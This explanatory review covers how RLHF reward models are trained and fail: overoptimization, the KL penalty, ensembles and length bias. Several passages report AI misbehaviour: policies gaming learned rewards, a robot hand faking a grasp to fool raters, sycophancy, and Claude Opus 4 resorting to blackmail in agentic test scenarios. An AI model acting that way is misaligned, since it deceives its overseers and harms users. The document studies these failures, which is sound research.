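# Learned reward models: what they encode, how they fail, and whether values learned from human comparisons are shallow

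## How reward models are trained from comparisons and what they are used for

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single numerical score for how much a person would favour that answer. Developers collect human choices between answers to the same prompt and train the network to predict those choices. They then use the scores to train a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning is the older, more general method of training a system by trial and error using a numerical reward. The system being trained is called the policy, which for a language model means the probabilities it gives to the possible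 answers to each prompt.

People do not read most of the answers that a policy produces during training. The reward model scores those answers instead, so the policy learns to follow the scores even where they don't match what people want.

### From watching behaviour to asking for comparisons

Reinforcement learning is easiest when someone can write down the reward, such as the points in a video game, but nobody knows how to write a formula for a well-scrambled egg. An older approach is to watch a person do the task and infer a reward that would explain their behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out this method, called inverse reinforcement learning, in 2000. It requires a demonstration, and people cannot demonstrate every task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of controlling a robot with many joints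 and a body quite unlike a human one.

Christiano and colleagues instead asked people which of two attempts looked better. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and typically took three to five seconds to choose. One network learned a reward from these choices while another, the policy, learned to maximise it. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip. The researchers found that they had to keep collecting comparisons during training, because fresh ones stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

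A year later, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed using the technique for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their users intend. In their proposal, a reward model learns from the user what the system should achieve, and reinforcement learning then works out how to achieve it. They assumed that machine learning can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Most of the later problems with reward models concern the first assumption. Leike and colleagues did not promise that the plan would work, and they left aside the question of whose preferences a system should learn.

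Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and their version became the template for language models. They called the resulting models InstructGPT. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### Collecting the comparisons and fitting the score

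Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by people to get a starting policy. About 40 contractors then ranked the models' answers to about 33,000 prompts, with four to nine answers per ranking. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons. Because of cost, most comparisons were each judged by a single contractor. When contractors judged the same comparisons, they agreed about 73% of the time.

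The raters were mostly English-speaking people in the United States and Southeast Asia, paid to follow OpenAI's instructions. Those instructions also influenced the ratings. During training they put helpfulness to the user first, while in the final evaluation the raters prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the model to the preferences of this group and of the researchers who directed it, and made no claim about human values in general.

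A reward model starts as a language model, whose last layer normally turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Ouyang and colleagues replaced that layer with one that outputs a single number. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which the new layer computes this number from the network's state at the last token, after the network has processed the whole prompt and answer. The reward model can be much smaller than the policy it is used to train. OpenAI used only reward models with 6 billion parameters, partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable.

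What connects the number to the human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning scores into the odds of winning a paired contest. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted preference depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% for the option with the higher reward, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compared this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts how often one player beats the other.

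Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen answer. Suppose the model scores A higher than B by 1. The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if the rater chose A, and −log 0.27, or about 1.31, if the rater chose B, in which case training narrows the gap. When 73 raters in 100 choose A, a gap of about 1 gives the lowest average loss, because a wider gap would raise the total loss on the 27 who chose B by more than it lowered it on the other 73.

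A reward gap measures how consistently people choose one answer over another, not how much better the answer is. A tidy layout that nearly everyone slightly prefers can therefore produce a wider gap than a serious error that many raters miss.

Comparisons determine only the gaps between rewards for answers to the same prompt, not the rewards themselves. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt leaves those gaps unchanged, so the formula makes the same predictions and the loss stays the same. A score of 4 on a request for a poem and a score of 2 on a medical question therefore don't, by themselves, show that the poem was the better piece of work. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

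To test how well reward models predict people's choices, Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models matched the choices of labelers they had trained on 72.4% of the time, about as often as one labeler agreed with another, and those of the unseen group 69.6% of the time. By that measure, the models predicted a labeler's choice nearly as well as another labeler would have, at least on answers like those in the data.

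### Turning scores into behaviour

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This leaves the policy unchanged, but generating each reply takes n times as much compute. Developers also use reward models to filter training data, and in *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) name another use, automated red-teaming, which is the search for prompts that make a model misbehave.

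Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The training algorithm (in InstructGPT's case one called proximal policy optimization, or PPO) raises the probability of answers that score well. If the score were all that counted, the policy could wander off into strange text on which the reward model had never seen a human judgement. Developers therefore charge it for leaving its starting point, and the quantity they maximize is

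average reward − β × KL(trained policy, starting policy)

The KL divergence is the average, over answers sampled from the trained policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become since the start of training. It is measured in nats, and at 1 nat a typical answer has become about 2.7 times as likely as it was. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence, so a small β lets the policy move further from its starting point and optimize the reward more aggressively. According to Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, a lecture from a 2026 course on RLHF, this penalty is the main tool practitioners use to keep a policy from training too hard on its reward.

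The best possible policy under this objective has a known form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

trained probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z depends only on the prompt and makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimal policy reweights the answers that the starting policy could already produce, so an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. The undetermined shift in the reward doesn't affect the optimal policy, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor.

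If the starting policy is equally likely to give two answers whose rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives them in a ratio of 73 to 27, the same as the expected split among raters. At β = 0.1 the ratio is about 22,000 to 1. At β = 0.05, the value *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used, it is about 485 million to 1. Real training stops short of the optimum, and what counts as a small β depends on the scale of the rewards. Still, a preference that a quarter of raters did not share can become close to a rule. An error of the same size in the reward model would grow in the same way.

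Developers can't compute the optimum directly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer, so they approach it by reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues avoided this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities. Z then cancels from the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry model, and the policy can train on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO still uses the same comparisons and the same assumption about how people make them.

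### What deployed systems use

By 2026, a single reward model rarely supplies all the reward used in training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes three current sources, which are human feedback, programs that check an answer, and written rubrics that a language model applies. Checking is common in mathematics and coding, where a program can compare a result with a known solution or run a test. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, recommends checkable rewards wherever a task permits them, because a program returns the same score every time using almost no compute, while a learned reward is an approximation with flaws the policy can exploit. Learned reward models are still used for open-ended helpfulness, which the book concedes mostly cannot be checked by a program.

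Two technical reports from the Chinese developer StepFun describe using different scoring methods for different kinds of task. For *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), rule-based checkers scored logic, code and instruction following, and a model judged answers in science and mathematics. For tasks without a checkable answer, StepFun trained a generative reward model, which is a language model that compares an answer with a fixed reference answer. It trained this model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers with essentially the Bradley–Terry loss. It also added a verifier to cut the reward model's training reward whenever that model reached the right preference by flawed reasoning, which suggests that StepFun did not consider a correct preference sufficient by itself. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar split for a model that handles images.

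The largest American companies disclose less, and they do not release their reward models. OpenAI has said that it combines several reward signals with different weights. Anthropic, in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, mentions that crowd workers help to improve its models through "preference selection", and describes the training after pretraining in about a sentence.

Outsiders have two kinds of evidence. The first is open-weight reward models, whose parameters anyone can download and examine. The five that Fein and colleagues tested had at most about 8 billion parameters, and nobody outside the companies knows how closely such models resemble the private ones. The second is post-mortems, in which a company explains what went wrong with a product, such as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and *Where the goblins came from* (2026). These cover systems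 that millions of people used, but the company decides what to publish and no one else can rerun the analysis.

### Scoring the scorers

The usual test of a reward model is whether it ranks answers correctly. *RewardBench* (2024), the first benchmark of this kind for RLHF, gave a better and a worse answer to each prompt, and a reward model passed an item by scoring the better one higher. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores had become associated with worse results after training.

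RewardBench 2, a harder successor by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. Outside the ties, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The ties are questions like "Name a color of the rainbow", where a good reward model should put every correct answer above every incorrect one without strongly favouring red over green. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the old benchmark. The best, an open 8-billion-parameter model called Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1. It scored 98.4 on staying on topic but only 66.3 on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

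A reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it works for best-of-n sampling, but it is a weak guide to how well it works for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 candidate answers on a set of standard tests, and the results correlated with benchmark scores at 0.87. They also trained a policy with each of 17 reward models, and those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave about equally good policies. Some of the top-scoring reward models produced poor policies because they came from a different family of language model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts.

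Part of the reason may be that a benchmark uses a fixed set of answers, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones and moves towards whatever scores well. Lambert calls reward model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because the model approximates the data, and the data capture people's preferences incompletely. A high benchmark score is evidence about how well the model approximates the data, but it is little evidence about how well the data capture those preferences.

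### What "shallow" might mean

A comparison records which output the rater preferred, but not why, or whether the rater would make the same choice after a week's thought. This is why some people suspect that a system trained on comparisons learns only shallow values. "Shallow" can refer to at least three different complaints, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

The complaint may be that the learned score rests on surface features of the text, with length as the standard example. One older open reward model had learned something about long answers but very little about arithmetic. Fein and colleagues gave it pairs of right and wrong answers to grade-school math problems. It did no better than chance when the two answers were of similar length, but it picked the right answer at a high rate when they padded that answer to more than twice the length.

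The complaint may instead be that comparisons record momentary approval. A person who gives a flattering reply a thumbs-up did like it, so a reward model that predicts the thumbs-up has predicted their reaction correctly. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that such feedback from ChatGPT users can favour more agreeable answers. A more accurate reward model would not fix this, because momentary approval is the wrong thing to predict.

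A third worry is that the values fail to carry over when familiar correlations break, as they may when a model moves from conversation to acting on its own. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that the great majority of alignment training for the Claude 4 models was ordinary RLHF data from chats, with no examples of a model using tools to carry out tasks. This had been enough for chat, but in fictional test scenarios where the model acted as an agent, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. Anthropic mainly blames tendencies left over from pretraining, which the chat data did too little to discourage. It reports that, after changes to the training, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in that test. These results are only indirect evidence about what any reward model had encoded, because they come from testing a finished policy.

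All of these problems could be engineering faults that cleaner data, a better reward model or a heavier KL penalty would fix, with people still supplying the comparisons. The more pessimistic view is that some would remain even if the reward model predicted every rater's choices perfectly, because those choices do not contain what the policy needs to learn.

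## What happens when a reward model is optimized too hard

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A reward model measures what raters prefer, and training makes that measure a target. At first the policy's answers improve as their scores rise. If training goes on long enough, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization.

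Detecting over-optimization requires two scores for each answer. The proxy reward is the learned score that training increases, and the gold reward is the standard the proxy is meant to approximate. Ideally, people would provide the gold reward by judging answers at every stage of training. But the differences between stages are small, so plotting a reliable curve of the gold reward would require a very large number of paid judgements.

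### A larger model in place of the raters

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that cost by using a model as the judge. They took OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

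The researchers then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling in one set of experiments and reinforcement learning in another, and tracked the gold reward throughout. One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest out of 100 was a sentence about a tornado stirring up sharp debris, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

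### The shape of the curve

Single prompts give jagged results like these, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth hump. Gao and colleagues fitted it with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The starting policy has a gold reward of zero. Roughly, a sets how steeply the gold reward climbs and b sets how strongly the curve bends back down. The researchers tried several formulas and kept the ones that fitted best, rather than deriving them from a theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 before sampling up to 60,000 answers to test it. The new results fell close to the curve.

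For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25, which don't come from the experiments, the peak is at d = a/(2b) = 2. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 samples.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
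| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

On this curve, the proxy score keeps rising with the number of samples, but the highest-scoring of 22,000 answers is no better than the highest-scoring of 6, and the highest-scoring of 24 million is no better than the first answer the policy gives.

With reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), so a modest fall in b moves the peak to a much larger d. Reinforcement learning also needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. Best-of-n selects among answers that the starting policy already gives, and its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each step of reinforcement learning changes the policy that the previous step produced. A divergence of 10 nats therefore represents a different amount of optimization for each method. In a plot of gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods look much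 more alike, although reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak.

Larger proxies were less prone to overoptimization. In both formulas, b fell smoothly and approximately logarithmically as the reward model grew. In the best-of-n formula, a also changed smoothly with size, while for reinforcement learning one value of a was enough for every size. These trends were regular enough to predict the peak gold reward from the size of the reward model.

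Training on more comparisons also raised the gold reward, though a and b changed less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not.

Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than the smaller policy and had less to gain, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold rewards. This suggests that stronger policies don't exploit a reward model faster than weaker ones, but the evidence is thin because the researchers tried only two sizes.

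### Why the gold reward falls

Part of the explanation is the winner's curse. In an auction, the highest bidder tends to be someone who has overestimated what the item is worth. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, apply this idea to best-of-n. The more answers a reward model scores, the more likely it is that the top score belongs to an answer it overrates. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same problem in models that control robots. As the number of candidates grew, selection increasingly favoured those with over-optimistic scores.

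Random error of this kind can make optimization disappointing, but it need not make answers worse. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Gao and colleagues proved that the expected gain in gold reward is then a fixed fraction of the gain in proxy reward:

variance of gold reward / (variance of gold reward + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real. The gold reward lags behind the proxy but never declines.

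Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Optimization then produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps. On this reading, noise mostly affects a and bad extrapolation mostly affects b, which would explain why b shrinks as reward models get larger and more robust. The fitted curves are consistent with this division but don't prove it.

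The researchers also described a failure in which a policy deliberately manipulates the reward model. They thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones. Their policies came from the GPT-3 family, so applying the formulas to current models is a large extrapolation.

Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, the expected true reward under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover. This lets a developer search for the best n efficiently, and they provide an algorithm for doing so. The algorithm needs a set of answers whose true rewards are already known from a gold standard.

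A simpler precaution is soft best-of-n, which picks an answer at random but gives higher-scoring answers better odds. Khalaf and colleagues found that it reduced the problem in language models. In the robot study, with 75 candidates, it helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both completing the task and avoiding safety violations under every type of scoring error.

### What the KL penalty can and cannot do

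Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning experiments without the KL penalty, then added it at several strengths. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward. Without the penalty, the gold reward rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. A run with the penalty followed the same curve but stopped partway along it, so stopping a run without the penalty early would have worked just as well.

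This makes sense if the reward itself is faulty, because the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't correct the reward it follows. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this argument and recommends correcting the reward instead. It also notes that developers have successfully trained large reasoning models with no KL penalty, in one case using rewards from fixed rules.

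Gao and colleagues warned that their result might depend on the training settings, and there is evidence that the KL penalty matters more than the result suggests. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared ordinary RLHF with an objective that makes no reference to the starting policy. In a 2.8-billion-parameter model, that objective led to overoptimization even under very tight limits on the size of each update. RLHF with a well-tuned KL penalty remained stable at ten times the highest learning rate that worked for the other objective. The two findings are compatible, because early stopping may work as well as a penalty when the gold reward is visible, but in real training nobody can see it to know when to stop.

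The reference point for the penalty also matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that periodically resetting the reference policy to the current policy worked better than using a weaker penalty from the start or weakening it gradually. The suggested reason is that each reset keeps the policy near answers on which the reward model has been reliable so far.

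Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues did in their early experiments. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula for reinforcement learning that k rounds of retraining, each covering an equal share of the distance d, would add b × d × log k to the gold reward. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round.

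### The same hump without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern with direct preference optimization (DPO), even though DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven values of β. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to those in the dataset.

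As the policies moved further from their starting point, the win rate rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well with win rate in place of gold reward, though a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Policies with a weak KL constraint often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model declined most, while the largest declined little or not at all under IPO, one of the three methods.

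Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to how loosely the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. One rater preferred the first to the second, another preferred the second, and nobody judged the third. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy gives the first two answers equal probability. A policy that gives each of them half the time meets that condition, but so does one that gives them equally rarely and the third almost always. Real datasets cover a tiny share of the possible answers, so a policy can fit the comparisons in many ways that shift probability onto answers nobody has judged. The researchers reproduced this drift in a small artificial environment. They also found that for DPO, accuracy in predicting the comparisons had little or no relationship with the quality of the summaries.

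### How much more data helps

If a few comparisons determine so little, collecting more should help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out by how much. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they showed that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

While K is smaller than log M, the gain from moving away from the starting policy grows in proportion to √K. This matches the early rise in Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, since their d is √K. Once K exceeds log M, the comparisons limit the gain, and further optimization risks exploiting errors in the proxy.

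The proof uses a simplified setting in which each possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers relevant. A policy that uses no information about the rewards gets the average reward. Very good answers are rare, so concentrating on them increases KL divergence, and a policy limited to K nats of divergence can gain at most σ√(2K).

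A separate argument gives the limit set by the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and contain no information about the rest, so choosing an answer outside the data yields only the average. The data contain about 2pM relevant answers, and the best conceivable policy picks the best of these. The expected maximum of that many draws from the bell curve exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

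A policy can come close to these limits. The construction uses the M comparisons to compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which gives a complete ranking if the labels are error-free. The policy then takes the highest-ranked answer from a random group of up to e^K relevant ones. Since the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, the result falls short of the upper limit only by a constant factor. A similar construction works when the labels are noisy.

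The gold model was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them, giving up to 300,000 comparisons. They then used each proxy to choose one of n answers to each new prompt, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward it reached at any n.

For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for the square root of M, and 57% for M itself. The experiment is therefore strong evidence of steeply diminishing returns, but much weaker evidence for the exact formula. The square root of log M did better in statistical tests for the two larger proxies, but log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels.

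Ignoring constants, increasing the number of comparisons M from 100,000 to a million raises √log M from 3.39 to 3.72, so ten times the data raises the ceiling by about 10%. Doubling the ceiling from its level at 100,000 comparisons would take 10²⁰ comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human raters or with policies trained by reinforcement learning. Their proof assumes that developers choose which pairs to compare without knowing anything about the rewards, so it doesn't cover new comparisons that target whatever the policy has started to exploit. Those comparisons may be the most valuable data to add.

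### Using several reward models

Another remedy is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and distrust high scores on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeating Gao and colleagues' experiment using open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each ensemble had five proxies, trained on the same data from different random starts. In some runs, the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among raters.

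Averaging the five scores did not always work, because one member's large error can still raise the average. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, worked better. With best-of-n, neither method led to overoptimization at up to 12,500 samples. With reinforcement learning, both methods reduced overoptimization, and adding a light KL penalty (β = 0.01) eliminated it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which lowered the gold reward considerably.

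Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*, which used comparisons made by people. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, then made five reward models per task from each copy. At a given size, all 25 reward models for a task were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet given the same 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs scored different ones highest more than half the time.

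An ensemble of reward models benefits from differences among its members. In a summarization test with the largest reward models, summaries chosen by an ensemble of five from separate pretraining runs beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble of five from a single pretraining run and averaged 85.3% for individual reward models.

But even reward models from separate pretraining runs shared some errors. After training for helpfulness, about half of a chat policy's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of those in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. A policy trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Every member of each ensemble gave these changes higher scores, so the members didn't disagree and there was nothing to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles are good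 at flagging borderline cases, but that far from the training data every member can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes an ensemble made of several scoring layers on one shared network. It performed as well as a full ensemble and took less time and memory. But its members share all their pretraining, so they probably make many of the same errors.

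### When rare errors are enormous

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then earn a very high average reward from wildly overrated answers that it almost never gives.

To see how, suppose the policy gives answers with a reward above t a total probability of 1/t. This adds at least about 1 to the average reward, however large t is. If the starting policy gave those answers a probability of q, the cost in KL divergence is about

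(1/t) × log(1/(t × q))

If q falls off as 1/t³, the KL divergence is about 0.014 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.00003 nats at t = 1,000,000, so the policy gains the reward with almost no penalty. Since nearly all of its answers are the same as before, their average quality hardly changes. If q instead falls off exponentially, as e^(−t), the divergence stays close to 1 nat however large t becomes, so the penalty still discourages the policy from pursuing the reward this way.

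Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, the true quality of the optimal policy's answers grows without bound as β shrinks towards zero.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found no clear sign of them. One model's scores for text from a chat model roughly followed a bell curve. A direct search for text with extreme rewards found little to exploit. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would diverge from the original model by about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, so it can't rule out worse cases. Developers could also prevent this particular failure by capping the reward.

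Independent light-tailed errors should not cause overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality. Whatever leads a reward model to overrate an answer may also make the answer worse, as excessive length can. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

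### The judge is also a model

In nearly all of these experiments, a model judged the policy's answers in place of people. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it doesn't capture overoptimization caused by differences between the labels and what people really intend. Their gold reward measures how far a policy has departed from what the 6-billion-parameter reward model favours, but it can't detect errors in that model or in the contractors' choices behind it. In the riddle about holes and water, the best of 30,000 answers described a pothole as a weakness that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model gave it 0.55, more than it gave "A sponge", so the experiment counted the pothole as the better answer.

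Eisenstein and colleagues found direct evidence that the choice of judge affects how much deterioration is measured. They assessed their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons as the proxy reward models, and again with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not trained on those comparisons. PaLM 2's judgements showed more deterioration under reinforcement learning, so the larger reward model had missed some of it.

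An error that human raters share would be even harder to detect. If raters like answers that agree with them, a gold model trained on their choices will probably like those answers too, and the gold reward can keep rising as the policy becomes more agreeable. Gao and colleagues cite an example from Christiano and colleagues, who used human feedback to train a robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned only to look as if it was grasping the ball. This fooled the people watching, so even a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would have rewarded it.

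## Preference for long answers, and corrections that overshot

When developers first applied RLHF to language models, the answers got longer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced this mainly to the reward models, whereas most researchers had attributed it to the training algorithm. The paper also found that length explained a large part of RLHF's apparent gains.

### How much of the gain was length

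Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of comparisons: human-judged answers to general questions (WebGPT), technical answers from Stack Exchange ranked by upvotes, and machine-generated dialogues (RLCD). On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens.

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average rewards within each bin. Increases within the bins would reflect improvements other than length. These increases made up only 2% of the total gain in reward on WebGPT, 27% on the dialogues, and 53% on Stack Exchange, where answers were already close to the length limit. Few WebGPT answers from before and after training had similar lengths, so they repeated the test with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept answers shorter, and the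 share was still only 15%.

They then discarded the learned reward and scored answers only on how close they came to a target length. On WebGPT, a panel of OpenAI models, standing in for human raters, preferred answers from the resulting policy to those from the starting policy 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained with the real reward model. The results were just as close on the other two datasets.

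The panel may also have favoured long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. The WebGPT policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy produced longer answers, averaging 141 tokens, but they won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target by writing fuller descriptions.

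The WebGPT raters preferred the longer answer in only 56% of comparisons. Yet when the reward model scored eight answers to the same prompt, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. The model learned little from the comparisons apart from length, which was an easy pattern to pick up. On most training pairs, it gave each answer close to a 50% chance of being preferred. When it was confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, including in most cases where it was wrong.

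One attempted remedy was to discard comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, this cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On the dialogues, it hardly changed the correlation with length. The method worked well only on Stack Exchange, where the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the starting policy and the panel preferred them to those from ordinary RLHF.

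Training on data that favors shorter answers may not remove the preference for long ones either. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, trained a reward model on comparisons in which the preferred answers were shorter on average. Its scores still correlated with length at 0.53, and their own method reduced this only to 0.47.

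### When a longer answer is better

Some of this correlation is legitimate, because longer answers often contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, with GPT-4 as the judge. Pasting the same answer three times made it less likely to win, while asking for more detail produced answers that were more likely to win. GPT-4 is a general language model, not a reward model, but the result suggests that a preference for length can partly be a preference for information.

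How much information people want depends on the question. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) contrast a request to "explain to me like I'm five", which calls for some length, with a question about what makes garlic spicy, which needs a direct answer. They found that an ordinary reward model misjudged 19% of WebGPT comparisons in which people preferred the longer answer, and 64% of those in which they preferred the shorter one.

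Two existing corrections, including Singhal and colleagues' balancing method, reduced errors in the second group to below 40%, but they raised errors in the first group to about 45% and lowered overall accuracy. Bu and colleagues instead trained the reward model to adjust the weight it gives length according to the prompt. Its error rates in the two groups were 30% and 47%, and its overall accuracy was slightly higher than the uncorrected model's.

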